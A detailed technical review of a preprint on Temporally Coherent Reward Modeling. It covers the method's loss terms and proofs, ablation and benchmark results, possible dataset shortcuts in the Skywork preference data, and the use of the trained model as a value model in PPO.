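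Xie and colleagues conclude that step correctness should not depend on the policy, and that rollout labels are therefore the wrong way to measure it. *SCAN* (2025) argues that a model trained on such labels estimates only the completing model's potential to reach the right answer. Jia and colleagues object that the labels make the error hard to locate. These criticisms are convincing when the aim is to judge steps, but they don't apply to predicting expected success for its own sake. Gao and colleagues state that giving every prefix the solution's final outcome as its label does not imply that each step was correct.

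Nikulkov's paper warns that the conditional expectation is "not intrinsic prefix quality", but it does not always distinguish the two. In an algebra example, it applies the σ function to the score after each step and loosely interprets the result as the probability that all steps so far are correct. The score drops at the step containing the error, as it should under either meaning, so the example cannot show which one the model has learned. Interpreting the result as a probability also requires a meaningful zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not provide.

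### Which meaning suits which use

The value of stopping is the right measure when the text might end there. A developer who has to cut off a response at a length limit, or decide whether more writing would improve it, needs to know how good the current text is as an answer. A reward model for complete responses can estimate this value directly, without any assumption about a policy. However, the value reflects little of the progress made towards an answer.

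An intermediate score that measures whether the text is correct so far is well suited to checking work. A teacher, an auditor or a developer looking for flawed reasoning behind right answers wants the same text to get the same verdict, regardless of who would continue it. However, someone has to define a correct step, which is feasible in mathematics but much harder for a letter of condolence or a travel plan, where labelers judge the overall result and there may be no single sentence that is right or wrong.

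The expected final reward is a suitable intermediate score for deciding what to generate next. A search program that can keep only a few partial responses should drop a correct opening that its policy rarely finishes well, and keep a flawed one that the policy usually repairs. PPO needs the same quantity to calculate advantages. This score also applies to any task with a final reward, so Nikulkov can aim for it using only preference labels, by adding loss terms to ordinary training.

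For some purposes, the best policy to average over may not be the one in training. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a method by Setlur and colleagues that, for each step, adds the current policy's chance of success to the improvement in a separate reference policy's chance since the previous step. In the tree, the changed policy gains nothing by choosing A over B. If the original policy were the reference, A would still earn credit, which would encourage the changed policy to keep choosing A while learning to complete it well.

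## How can training make every position predict the final reward?

A model can learn to predict the outcome at every position if its training loss covers every position. Researchers first tried this on math problems, because a program can check the final answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled 100 solutions from a GPT-3 model for each of about 7,500 problems and labeled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict that label after every token. Compared with a verifier that made one prediction at the end, it learned more slowly but eventually picked better solutions. The end-only verifier did about as well once they added dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training to limit overfitting. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving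 math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a model to predict the same kind of label after each step instead of each token. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. They suspected that recognizing a correct step is easier than working out the answer, and warned that the result might not hold outside math.

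Preference data has no such label, so Nikulkov uses the reward model's own final score as the target. He calls the method Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM).

### Two more terms in the loss

TCRM keeps the Bradley-Terry loss on the final scores and adds two penalties for each response. If r(k) is the score at token k and r(K) is the final score, the penalties are

lookahead = sum of (r(k) − SG[r(K)])² over all tokens before the last

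smoothness = sum of (r(k−1) − SG[r(k)])² over all pairs of neighboring tokens

The lookahead term compares each intermediate score with the final score, and the smoothness term compares it with the next score. SG stands for stop-gradient, which means that the training program treats the number in the brackets as a constant. The penalty can then change the earlier score to match the later one, but not the other way round. The full loss for a preference pair is

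Bradley-Terry loss + 0.1 × (smoothness of both responses) + 0.01 × (lookahead of both responses)

Everything in this formula comes from scores that the model can compute in its usual single pass, so TCRM needs no extra labels and no new layers. For the five-token response to "What is seven times eight?", the penalties are:

| Token | Score | Squared gap to final score | Squared gap to next score |
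|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.4 | 3.61 | 0.09 |
| is | 0.1 | 4.84 | 3.24 |
| 56 | 1.9 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| . | 1.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| end of sequence | 2.3 | (none) | (none) |
| Sum | | 8.86 | 3.59 |

The response's penalties add 0.1 × 3.59 + 0.01 × 8.86 = 0.45 to the loss, and the rejected response adds its own. If the rejected response had a final score of 0.8, the Bradley-Terry loss would be 0.20.

Both penalties raise the score at "is", since the next score and the final score are both higher. At "56", lookahead raises the score towards 2.3, while smoothness lowers it towards 1.8. Smoothness has the stronger effect there because its weight is ten times as large, though its gap is only a quarter as large. The stop-gradient prevents both penalties from lowering the score at "56" towards the preceding 0.1.

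The formula sums the penalties over tokens. If the training code does the same, a 500-token response contributes about a hundred times as many penalty terms as this one, while the Bradley-Terry loss adds one term per pair regardless of length. Maystre and colleagues, whose loss is similar, average over the prefixes of each text so that long texts don't get more weight.

Nikulkov says the stop-gradient is there to stabilize learning and protect the final scores. Without it, training could close the gap between a noisy early score and a good final score by making the final score worse. But the same weights produce every score, so an update that improves the score at token 30 can still change the final score.

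### Why squared error leads to the average

Nikulkov proves in his Lemma 1 that the lookahead penalty has its minimum at the expected final score. The proof is short. Take one prefix, and let Z be the final score, which depends on how the response continues. Let m be the average of Z over the continuations, and let f be the score that the model gives the prefix. Then Z − f = (Z − m) + (m − f), and squaring both sides gives

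(Z − f)² = (Z − m)² + 2(Z − m)(m − f) + (m − f)²

Now average over the continuations. The model has to choose f without access to the rest of the response, so m − f is the same number for every continuation. Z − m averages to zero, because m is the average of Z. The middle term therefore disappears:

E[(Z − f)²] = E[(Z − m)²] + (m − f)²

The first term on the right measures how much the final scores vary and doesn't depend on f. The second term is zero when f = m and positive otherwise, so the best prediction is the expected final score.

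In the tree from the previous section, token A led to a final reward of 4 with probability 0.75 and to 0 otherwise. The average is 3, and a score of 3 has an expected squared error of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3. A score of 2 or 4 has an expected squared error of 4, which matches the formula.

The result depends on squaring the error. With absolute error, a score of 3 would have an expected penalty of 1.5 and a score of 4 only 1, because expected absolute error is lowest at the median. A prefix that fails one time in four would then get the same score as a prefix that never fails.

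### Working backward from the end

The smoothness penalty gives the same result less directly (Lemma 2). We keep the final scores fixed and choose the score one token earlier to minimize its expected squared distance from the final score, which makes it the expected final score by Lemma 1. We then choose the score one token before that to predict the score we just found, and continue back to the start. Each score is then the average of the possible next scores, so every score equals the expected final score by the averaging argument in the previous section.

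In the tree, both penalties are smallest at the scores already calculated: 3 after A, 1 after B and 2 at the start. Any weighted sum of the two is therefore also smallest at these scores, at least under the ideal conditions that the lemmas assume.

The order of the steps matters. Suppose that training instead minimized the sum of all the squared differences at once, with the final scores fixed and every earlier score free to move. Each score r(k) then appears in two differences, one with the score before it and one with the score after it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

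2(r(k) − r(k−1)) + 2(r(k) − E[r(k+1)]) = 0

so r(k) = (r(k−1) + E[r(k+1)]) / 2

Each score is now halfway between the previous score and the expected next one. In the tree, the start stays at 2, but the score after A falls from 3 to 2.5 and the score after B rises from 1 to 1.5. The expected sum of squared changes, which training would minimize, drops from 3 to 2.5. But the scores are worse predictions, because the expected final reward after A is 3 and the score is only 2.5.

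The distortion is much larger in a long response. If the tenth token settled the outcome and another hundred tokens followed, the score would move in a straight line from its old value to the final score. Only about 1% of the change would occur at the tenth token, so the trajectory would be useless for identifying it.

The stop-gradient keeps the penalty from pulling each score toward the previous one. When the penalty compares r(k−1) with r(k), it treats r(k) as a constant, so their difference doesn't contribute to the derivative with respect to r(k). The penalty therefore trains each score only to predict the next one.

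This makes "smoothness" a slightly misleading name. Nikulkov introduces the term by noting that most tokens are filler, so neighboring scores should usually be close, and he expects some trade-off between smoothness and accuracy at the tokens that matter. With the stop-gradient and under the lemma's assumptions, there is no trade-off. Training reduces the jump at "56" only by raising the score at "is", and only as far as "56" was predictable. Jumps at unpredictable tokens remain and are still penalized. A real network could still have a trade-off, because it computes all its scores with the same weights.

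Real training also updates all positions together, rather than finishing one before starting the next, so it uses next-token scores that are themselves still wrong. Maystre and colleagues prove that repeated updates still converge from any starting point in a simplified setting, with a limited number of states and a separately stored prediction for each. The result approaches the true probabilities as the dataset grows. In that setting, however, information about the outcome moves back only one position per round of updates, so it would need about 200 rounds to reach the start of a 200-token response. A neural network can be faster because an update at one position changes the scores at others. The lookahead penalty avoids the delay by comparing every position with the final score.

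### Monte Carlo, temporal differences and mixtures

Nikulkov shows that his lookahead and smoothness penalties have the same form as the two standard ways to train a value function in reinforcement learning. Lookahead moves each score towards the final score, as Monte Carlo training moves the value of each state towards the reward received afterwards. Smoothness moves each score towards the next score, as temporal-difference (TD) training moves the value of each state towards the estimated value of the next state. The match holds only if all the reward arrives at the end and later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

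In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward comes from outside the value function. In TCRM, the same model produces both the intermediate scores and the final score, so the final score changes throughout training. Early in training, the intermediate scores are therefore trained to predict a final score that doesn't yet rank responses well.

Monte Carlo targets are correct on average but noisy. In the multiplication example, the prefix "It is" has an expected reward of 1.9, but any single response gives it a target of 2.3 or −1.7. A TD target is less noisy if the next prediction averages over many endings. But if that prediction is wrong, the error spreads to earlier positions.

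Using both penalties pulls the score r at every position before the last toward a single weighted average of the next score N and the final score F. The weighted sum 0.01(r − F)² + 0.1(r − N)² is smallest at r = (F + 10N) / 11, so this target is about 91% the next score and 9% the final score.

Maystre and colleagues mix the two in another way. Their loss, TC-λ, is for classifiers that output a probability for each possible label. If p(t) is the prediction after token t, the target z(t) comes from working backward:

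z(T) = the true label

z(t) = λ × z(t+1) + (1 − λ) × p(t+1)

The setting λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, every target is the true label, which is Monte Carlo training. With λ = 0, every target before the last is the next prediction, which is one-step TD. The loss is the cross-entropy between p(t) and z(t), with a stop-gradient on z(t). Cross-entropy is a standard penalty for predicted probabilities and, like squared error, has its minimum at the expected target. For a correct response with invented probabilities of correctness, the targets are:

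| Token | Prediction | Target, λ = 1 | Target, λ = 0.5 | Target, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.60 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| is | 0.50 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 56 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| . | 0.90 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| end of sequence | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In TC-λ, the true label's share of the target shrinks by a factor of λ with each token back from the end. Nikulkov used λ = 0.95 when he adapted TC-λ to preference data for comparison. At that value, the share is 60% ten tokens before the end and 0.6% a hundred tokens before it, so the early targets in a long response consist almost entirely of other predictions. TCRM instead gives the final score the same 9% share at every position.

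### When one-step targets need less data

The main theoretical argument for TD is that it can learn more from the same data. Maystre and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of T layers, each containing W states. A sequence starts in a random state of the first layer, moves to a random state in each following layer, and ends in outcome 0 or outcome 1 with equal probability. The task is to estimate the probability of reaching outcome 1 from a given state in the first layer. The true probability is 0.5.

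The direct method counts how many of the sequences that started in that state ended in outcome 1. The one-step method estimates how often each state leads to each state in the next layer, and combines those frequencies with the estimated probabilities for the next layer. As the number of sequences grows, the one-step method's expected squared error approaches 1/W of the direct method's.

With ten states per layer and 200 sequences, about 20 sequences start in any given state, so the direct estimate has a standard error of about 0.11. Dividing the squared error by ten gives a standard error of about 0.035, the same as a direct estimate would have if all 200 sequences had started in that state. The one-step method can use nearly all the data because sequences from different starting states later pass through the same states.

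Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, explain the effect with an online shop, an example Maystre and colleagues took from them. The shop wants to know which of 100 versions of a web page leads to the most sales. Each visitor sees one version at random and can click through to a checkout page to buy. Suppose each version has 1,000 visitors, 10% of them click through, and 5% of those buy. The direct method compares the versions using about five sales each. The one-step method multiplies each version's click rate by a single purchase rate for the checkout page, estimated from about 500 sales across all versions.

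The one-step method assumes that everyone at the checkout is equally likely to buy, whichever version they came from. If one version attracts people who click out of curiosity and never buy, the method will overrate it, and more data won't correct the error.

Cheikhi and Russo also prove how large the benefit is in general. For each state that can follow a given starting state, they calculate the share of all visits to it that came through the starting state. The ratio of the two methods' squared errors is a weighted average of these shares. In the layered chain, the share is 1/W. If later states are reachable only through the starting state, the share is 1 and the two methods are equally accurate.

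Text is a case of the second kind. A prefix contains everything written so far, so two responses that begin differently never reach the same prefix, even if their last hundred words are identical. Every visit to a longer prefix also passed through its shorter ones. One-step training would therefore have no advantage for a model that stored a separate value for every prefix. Cheikhi and Russo make the same point about their shop example, where the advantage disappears if the state records which version the visitor saw as well as the checkout page.

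Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not strictly apply to language models, because it assumes a separate prediction for each of a limited number of states, but they expect the intuition to carry over. A neural network may have similar hidden states for "The answer is 56" and "Seven eights are 56", so what it learns from one response affects its predictions for the other. This brings back both the benefit of pooling and the risk from the shop example, since two prefixes may end in the same sentence while only one of them contains an earlier false claim that labelers will punish.

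Their experiments suggest that some of the benefit carries over. They trained a 125-million-parameter language model to sort medical abstracts into 23 categories and averaged the results over ten runs. With only the first four tokens of an abstract, accuracy was 33.7% with TC-λ and 30.5% with the direct loss. With the full abstract, it was 81.8% and 81.1%. In the same task, λ = 1 was never the best setting at any prefix length they tested. However, the direct loss did slightly better than TC-λ on full texts in one of their other three datasets.

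### What the lemmas leave out

The lemmas assume that training can average over all the ways a prefix might continue, and that the model can give each prefix any score. Neither assumption holds in practice. Nikulkov's training set has about 72,000 pairs of responses, so after the first few words nearly every prefix occurs only once. The average final score for such a prefix is just the final score of that one response.

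A model that could memorize the whole training set would give every token the final score from the point where a response became unique. Its trajectories would be flat from there on, and both penalties would be zero. Its scores would then reflect how each training response ended instead of what a reader could expect from the text so far. The lemmas don't cover its behavior on new responses.

Nikulkov trains TCRM on only one pass through the data, which gives it some protection against memorization. When the model scores a training response, it has not yet been updated on that response, so it can't have memorized the ending and must predict from similar prefixes, such as those that open with a refusal or contain an arithmetic slip. If the model gives similar prefixes similar scores, the squared error is lowest when those scores are near the average final reward for those responses.

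The averaging in TCRM therefore comes from generalization, and its quality depends on which prefixes the network represents similarly. If the network grouped responses that contain a subtle error with ones that don't, both would get the same intermediate score, halfway between their proper values. This problem was easier for Cobbe and colleagues because 100 solutions to the same question will share more of their openings than two responses will.

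Lemmas 1 and 2 also treat the final score as fixed, but TCRM trains it along with everything else. The proofs therefore don't rule out that the extra penalties will make the final scores worse.

### What each term does on its own

Nikulkov tested for this by training Llama 3.1 8B with one penalty at a time and varying its weight. The table gives final-token accuracy followed by middle-token accuracy, in percent. The last two columns follow the captions in his appendix.

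| Weight | Smoothness only | Lookahead only, with stop-gradient | Lookahead only, without stop-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6 / 53.4 | 92.6 / 53.4 | 92.6 / 53.4 |
| 0.003 | 92.6 / 55.0 | 92.4 / 65.6 | 92.8 / 65.9 |
| 0.01 | 92.4 / 55.3 | 92.7 / 77.9 | 92.6 / 77.8 |
| 0.03 | 92.4 / 56.1 | 92.0 / 80.3 | 92.3 / 82.0 |
| 0.1 | 92.4 / 61.1 | 88.3 / 66.8 | 90.8 / 81.3 |
| 0.3 | 92.3 / 67.1 | 88.4 / 73.5 | 89.4 / 72.8 |
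| 1 | 91.9 / 75.5 | 72.8 / 68.4 | 83.8 / 70.5 |
| 3 | 91.5 / 82.1 | 79.7 / 65.4 | 83.6 / 81.0 |
| 10 | 87.3 / 76.7 | (not reported) | (not reported) |

Lookahead works at a much lower weight than smoothness. At a weight of 0.01, it raises middle-token accuracy from 53.4% to 77.9% without reducing final-token accuracy. Smoothness needs a weight of 3 to raise middle-token accuracy to 82.1%, and final-token accuracy then falls from 92.6% to 91.5%.

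This is probably because a trajectory can be smooth without being informative. Suppose the first 199 of 200 tokens have the same score, and the final score is d points away. The smoothness penalty is then d², from the single jump at the end, while the lookahead penalty is 199 times as large. The results at a smoothness weight of 0.1 resemble this example. The mean squared change per token fell from 7.98 to 0.05, but the mean squared gap to the final score fell only from 11.41 to 4.60, and the midpoint score ranked only 61.1% of pairs correctly.

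Combining the two penalties gives higher middle-token accuracy than using either one alone. With weights of 0.1 for smoothness and 0.01 for lookahead, the main TCRM model built on Llama 3.1 8B has an accuracy of 84.7% at middle tokens and 92.5% at the final token. Nikulkov doesn't describe a separate validation set. If he chose the weights using the held-out pairs, these accuracies would be too high, though only slightly, since there are about 8,000 pairs.

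Weighting lookahead more heavily makes the final scores less accurate, with or without the stop-gradient. With the stop-gradient, final-token accuracy drops to 88.3% at a weight of 0.1 and to 72.8% at a weight of 1, then rises to 79.7% at a weight of 3. This erratic pattern suggests unstable training as well as a conflict between objectives. Nikulkov gives one result per setting without error bars, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise. He reports the final-token accuracy of a Llama-based TCRM model as 92.5% in one place and 92.1% in another, apparently for the same settings.

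The table also contradicts his stated reason for using the stop-gradient, which is that final-token accuracy degrades faster without it. According to the captions, accuracy degrades faster with it. At a weight of 0.1, accuracy is 88.3% with the stop-gradient and 90.8% without.

Either Nikulkov swapped the captions or the sentence is wrong, and two details suggest the captions are right. First, without a stop-gradient, both scores can move to close a gap, so the remaining gaps should be smaller. The results captioned as having no stop-gradient have the smaller mean squared gap to the final score at every weight, for example 0.45 against 1.74 at a weight of 0.1. Second, the appendix repeats the stop-gradient results under a caption that simply describes lookahead training, and Nikulkov's standard method uses the stop-gradient. If the captions are right, his published results don't support his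 reason for using it, at least for lookahead. He makes the same claim about smoothness but doesn't report the numbers. At the lookahead weight he uses, 0.01, the stop-gradient makes almost no difference.

A second inconsistency could matter more. The appendix of the preprint, dated April 28, 2026, says that the main models use three regularization terms, but Nikulkov defines only two and lists only two weights. He adds that each of his three measures of coherence improves most with its own term. The smoothness term corresponds to the change per token and the lookahead term to the gap from the final score, which would leave middle-token accuracy for the missing term. The mention of a third term may be left over from an earlier draft. But if the main models did use a third term aimed at the midpoint, the two published terms would not fully account for the models' 84.7%, and other researchers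 could not reproduce the method from its description. The single-penalty runs, the best of which reached 82.1%, would be unaffected.

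## How close do trained models come to that prediction?

Nikulkov built TCRMs from the same seven base models as his ordinary reward models and used the same training and test pairs, from the public Skywork collection. He also used this data to train models with two competing methods. His version of TC-λ adds a temporal-consistency penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss. The implicit reward method scores a token by comparing its probability under the trained model with that under a reference model.

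### Accuracy at the end and at the midpoint

Each cell gives final-token accuracy followed by middle-token accuracy, in percent.

| Base model | TCRM | TC-λ | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 84.2 / 63.5 | 84.0 / 52.6 | 78.2 / 73.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 / 57.6 | 86.5 / 54.9 | 79.8 / 75.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.7 / 78.1 | 89.7 / 64.5 | 83.3 / 78.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.4 / 74.3 | 90.0 / 62.0 | 83.0 / 77.8 |
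| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.5 / 84.7 | 92.3 / 71.7 | 84.4 / 79.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.6 / 88.7 | 92.5 / 86.3 | 83.4 / 79.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.6 / 88.9 | (not reported) | 82.6 / 78.3 |

TCRM's final accuracy is always within 0.6 points of the ordinary reward model's, so the extra loss terms lower it only slightly, if at all. Midpoint accuracy improves for every base model, by anywhere from 5 points for Qwen3 1.7B to 34 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

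For Qwen3 32B, Nikulkov reports an improvement from 60.1% with the ordinary reward model to 88.9%, a gain of 28.8 points. The abstract gives the improvement as 50% to 88.9%, but the 50% comes from a different model.

Larger models mostly do better, though 1.7B does worse than 0.6B and 8B does worse than 4B. Between Qwen3 8B and 14B, TCRM rises from 74.3% to 88.7% and TC-λ from 62.0% to 86.3%. Size may not be the only reason, because the 14B model was also trained with smaller batches and therefore more updates. Training the 8B model with the 14B model's batch size would show how much the extra updates matter.

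The implicit reward has clearly better midpoint accuracy than TCRM at 0.6B, 1.7B and 8B, and matches it at 4B. But its final accuracy is 6 to 11 points below the ordinary reward model's and barely improves with model size. Differences in training could explain some of that deficit. Nikulkov trained the implicit reward with different software, because his usual program was unstable for it, and used a learning rate one-twentieth as high.

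TCRM's advantage over TC-λ may also partly reflect the choice of λ. Nikulkov used λ = 0.95, which gives the final score almost no influence on the targets in the first half of a long response. With λ = 0.99, the final score would make up 8% of the target at the midpoint of a 500-token response, close to the 9% in TCRM. Nikulkov tried two forms of the TC-λ penalty but reports only one value of λ.

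He also tested complete responses on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. TCRM scored highest overall of the four methods at Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 8B. At 14B it scored 71.1, below the ordinary model's 72.2 and TC-λ's 72.6, which contradicts his statement that TCRM consistently beats the alternatives at larger sizes. TC-λ and the implicit reward also beat TCRM at 0.6B and 1.7B. These results support the claim that TCRM roughly preserves the quality of final scores, but they don't show that it reliably improves them.

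All these results come from one author's experiments and have no error bars. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication.

### What can a midpoint score pick up?

The 32B TCRM model ranks 88.9% of pairs correctly at the midpoint of the responses and 93.6% at the end. This gain is surprisingly small given that more than a third of the Skywork pairs are math problems, where the answer usually comes last.

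The model may be recognizing a sound method or an early mistake. Or it may have learned stylistic features, such as formatting or a typical opening, that tend to go with the preferred response. Such features would appear early and help predict the label, so a model that used them could still estimate the expected final score correctly. But its trajectory would contain little information about whether the response was going well. Nikulkov doesn't test this second explanation, though the data give some reasons to take it seriously.

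*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 73% of the pairs in the collection come from Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets. For each Magpie prompt, a Llama model wrote five responses, and an existing reward model called ArmoRM scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. A new reward model can therefore do well on most of the collection by imitating ArmoRM, including any stylistic preferences ArmoRM has.

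Another 8% of the pairs come from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, and contrast a refusal with a response that complies. The first sentence usually shows which response is the refusal. The reward model then only has to classify the request as harmful or not, and the rest of the response matters little. High midpoint accuracy on these pairs is legitimate, but it isn't evidence that the model can follow a chain of reasoning.

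The collection also contains a shortcut. *RM-R1* (2025), a paper on reward models that reason before judging, reports that in every pair from one source, Magpie Ultra, only the rejected response contains a stray chat-formatting marker. This source makes up about 30% of the collection and consists mainly of math and code. If the marker usually appeared in the first half of the response, a model that recognized only the marker would rank those pairs correctly at the midpoint and guess on the rest, for an accuracy of about 65%. The shortcut would also inflate final accuracy.

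Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, measured how much of the preference signal comes early. They cut the responses in several preference datasets to a fraction of their length, trained ordinary reward models on what was left, and tested the models on the first RewardBench. Using the version of the Skywork data that Nikulkov used and a 2B model, they got these results:

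| Share of each response kept for training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 75.9% |
| 50% | 75.9% |
| 40% | 76.4% |
| 25% | 69.9% |

So a small model learns as much from the first 40% of each response as from all of it. This fits the style hypothesis, but early text can also differ in substance, for instance when one response misreads the question. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated responses may improve benchmark results while moving models further from what people value.

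Maystre and colleagues found an even earlier signal in a half-billion-parameter verifier trained with TC-λ. After eight tokens, the verifier was almost 70% accurate at telling correct responses from incorrect ones. Eight tokens rarely contain much reasoning, so if the test pooled different problems, the verifier could have done well by recognizing which problems were hard. That explanation can't account for TCRM's middle-token accuracy, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

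The metric compares responses at their own midpoints, which creates another possible shortcut. If one response has 600 tokens and the other 200, it compares the scores at token 300 and token 100. Scores that simply rose with position would favor the longer response, even though nothing in its first half showed how long it would be. This would raise the accuracy if labelers tended to prefer longer responses. Comparing both responses at token 100 would remove this advantage.

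### Do midpoint scores transfer?

If midpoint scores depended on quirks of the Skywork data, they should do worse on other datasets. Nikulkov tested Skywork-trained models on UltraFeedback and on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, where people chose between responses.

| Test data | Ordinary model, final token | TCRM, final token | TCRM, middle token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 92.6% | 92.1% | 84.6% |
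| UltraFeedback | 71.7% | 75.4% | 71.1% |
| Helpful-Harmless | 61.9% | 62.6% | 58.0% |

On Helpful-Harmless, the same TCRM model's midpoint accuracy drops from 84.6% to 58.0%, but its final accuracy drops by a similar amount, from 92.1% to 62.6%. Part of the drop comes from the test data, since even a TCRM model trained on Helpful-Harmless reaches only 66.1% at the midpoint and 72.5% at the end. The model trained on Skywork scores about 8 points lower than that model at the midpoint and 10 points lower at the end.

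Nikulkov concludes that the intermediate scores generalize about as well as the final ones, and the figures support this. They are also evidence against the version of the style hypothesis in which only the midpoint scores depend on cues specific to Skywork. But they don't rule out that the midpoint and final scores use the same cues, because both would then fall together, as they do here.

A more informative test would use pairs with similar style and a late difference in quality. The Skywork collection already includes about 8,500 pairs from the OffsetBias dataset that could help. Liu and colleagues describe the rejected responses in that dataset as text that seems well formed but contains specific errors. About 850 of these pairs should be in the held-out tenth, enough to measure accuracy to within roughly three points. TCRM's midpoint accuracy should be much lower on pairs whose errors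 come in the second half, because no reader could detect those errors earlier. High accuracy on those pairs would suggest that the model uses a shortcut.

### Testing the scores as expectations

Ranking pairs correctly doesn't show that an intermediate score equals the expected final score. Doubling all the midpoint scores would leave every ranking unchanged but make most of the predictions wrong. Nikulkov therefore tests whether the two are equal in three other ways, using the Skywork data and dividing each response into a hundred equal parts.

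He first measures bias, the average difference between the intermediate and final scores. On average, early scores are lower than final scores for chosen responses and higher for rejected ones, and both differences shrink towards zero as the response continues. He calls this pattern intuitive, but a perfect predictor would show it too, so it can't be used to judge whether the scores are right.

The tree from earlier makes this clear. Its correct scores were 2 at the start, 3 after token A and 1 after token B. Suppose labelers choose every response that ends with a reward of 4 or 2 and reject every response that ends with 0. The correct scores then have these averages:

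| Responses | Start | After first token | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 2.00 | 2.20 | 3.20 |
| Rejected | 2.00 | 1.67 | 0.00 |

The chosen responses start 1.2 points too low and the rejected ones 2 points too high, although every score is exactly right given the text so far. The apparent bias comes from sorting the responses by how they turned out. A fair test would average over all responses, or over groups defined by something known at that point in the text, such as the current score or the topic of the prompt. In the tree, 62.5% of responses are chosen, so the overall bias is 0.625 × (−1.2) + 0.375 × 2 = 0. Nikulkov reports only separate averages for chosen and rejected responses.

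Next he finds that the squared prediction error shrinks as more of the response becomes available, as it would for true expectations. But many wrong scores would also pass this test. In the tree, the distorted scores after the first token are 2.5 and 1.5 instead of 3 and 1, yet the squared error still falls from 3 at the start to 2.25 after that token and then to zero.

TCRM's error doesn't reach zero before the end because its score jumps at the end-of-sequence token. The justified size of that jump depends on how likely the response was to end there. By the earlier formula for an increment, if the policy had a 90% chance of stopping, the jump should be only a tenth of the difference between the value of stopping and the value of continuing. A one-point jump would then require a ten-point difference. Large jumps after an obvious closing sentence are therefore more likely to be prediction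 errors.

The most informative check is whether the intermediate score is correlated with the residual, which is the final score minus the intermediate score. If the intermediate score is a true expectation, the two should be uncorrelated, since any correlation could be used to improve the prediction. Nikulkov finds a positive correlation and acknowledges that the scores are only approximate expectations.

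A positive correlation means that the scores are too close together. When the intermediate score is high, the final score tends to be higher still, and when it is low, the final score tends to be lower. Scores of 2.5 and 1.5 in the tree would be too close together, because the average final rewards are 3 and 1. Spreading such scores further apart would make them more accurate, even with no new information. Nikulkov takes the correlation as a sign that the model isn't fully using the information in the text, but a model that gave every prefix in this tree a score of 2 would ignore information and still have uncorrelated residuals.

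One possible cause is that the target moves during training. As the reward model learns to rank responses, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the final scores of good and bad responses further apart. The intermediate scores have to change with them, and may still lag behind after a single pass through the data.

### How much of the movement is real?

The published averages allow another check. If intermediate scores are true expectations of the final score, their average squared gap from it equals the average sum of the squared changes still to come. The ordinary Llama reward model failed this check badly. Liu and colleagues report that the average Skywork response is 527 tokens long, so an average position has roughly 250 tokens left. For the Llama-based TCRM model, the mean squared change is 0.06 per token. If changes were equally large throughout, the mean squared gap should be about 250 ×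 0.06 = 15, but Nikulkov measured 1.22.

By this estimate, about nine-tenths of the squared movement cancels out and so doesn't represent lasting changes in the prediction. The estimate would be wrong if nearly all the movement came in the first few percent of the response, but the jumps at the end make that unlikely.

The remaining noise is a minor problem for the level of the score. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.17 points at each token could produce all of the movement. The noise is a bigger problem for increments, because subtracting neighboring scores removes most of the signal and keeps the noise. A trajectory can therefore show fairly well how a response is going, even if it is a poor guide to which token changed the response's prospects.

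TCRM has the smallest gap of the four methods for every base model, which Nikulkov calls the strongest evidence that its scores best approximate the expectation. However, the gap also depends on how widely a model's final scores are spread. In his cross-dataset results, a TCRM model trained on UltraFeedback has a mean squared gap of 0.45 on Skywork responses, against 1.23 for the one trained on Skywork. But the UltraFeedback model ranks those responses much less accurately, both at the midpoint and at the end. Its smaller gap may only mean that its final scores are closer together. Dividing the gap by the variance of the final scores would make the comparison fairer.

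The direct way to test an intermediate score is to generate many continuations from the same prefix and average their final scores. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) does this for individual tokens, though not to test a reward model. It generates 256 complete continuations from the prefix before a token and another 256 with the token appended. The difference between the two average rewards estimates the token's advantage, which is (1 − p)(V₁ − V₂) in the earlier notation. The paper then divides this by 1 − p to get V₁ − V₂, the token's gain over the policy's alternatives.

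The same procedure could test TCRM's increments. The 32B model's typical increment is about 0.1 points, and its intermediate scores typically differ from the final score by about 0.6. If final scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across continuations, sampling 256 continuations before and 256 after an increment would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.05 points. That is precise enough to check large increments individually and smaller ones on average.

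Open Llama models wrote most of the Skywork responses, so researchers could generate continuations with the same models. They would have to account for how the dataset was built: it uses the best and worst of five responses, so its outcomes are more extreme than those of ordinary rollouts. Nikulkov doesn't report any rollout test.

### One model for both jobs in PPO

He does test whether TCRM can replace PPO's value model. In this experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was the policy, and the reward and value models also started from it. The control run used an ordinary reward model and trained a separate value model in the usual way. Nikulkov compared it with runs that used TCRM as the reward model and in one of three ways as the value model:

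- Full fine-tuning starts the value model from TCRM's weights and then trains all of them.
- The LoRA version keeps TCRM's weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights for predicting values.
- The frozen version uses TCRM unchanged for both jobs.

| | Ordinary PPO | LoRA | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak memory per GPU | 75.1 GB | 54.9 GB | 54.8 GB |
| Time per training step | 66.4 s | 67.7 s | 54.1 s |
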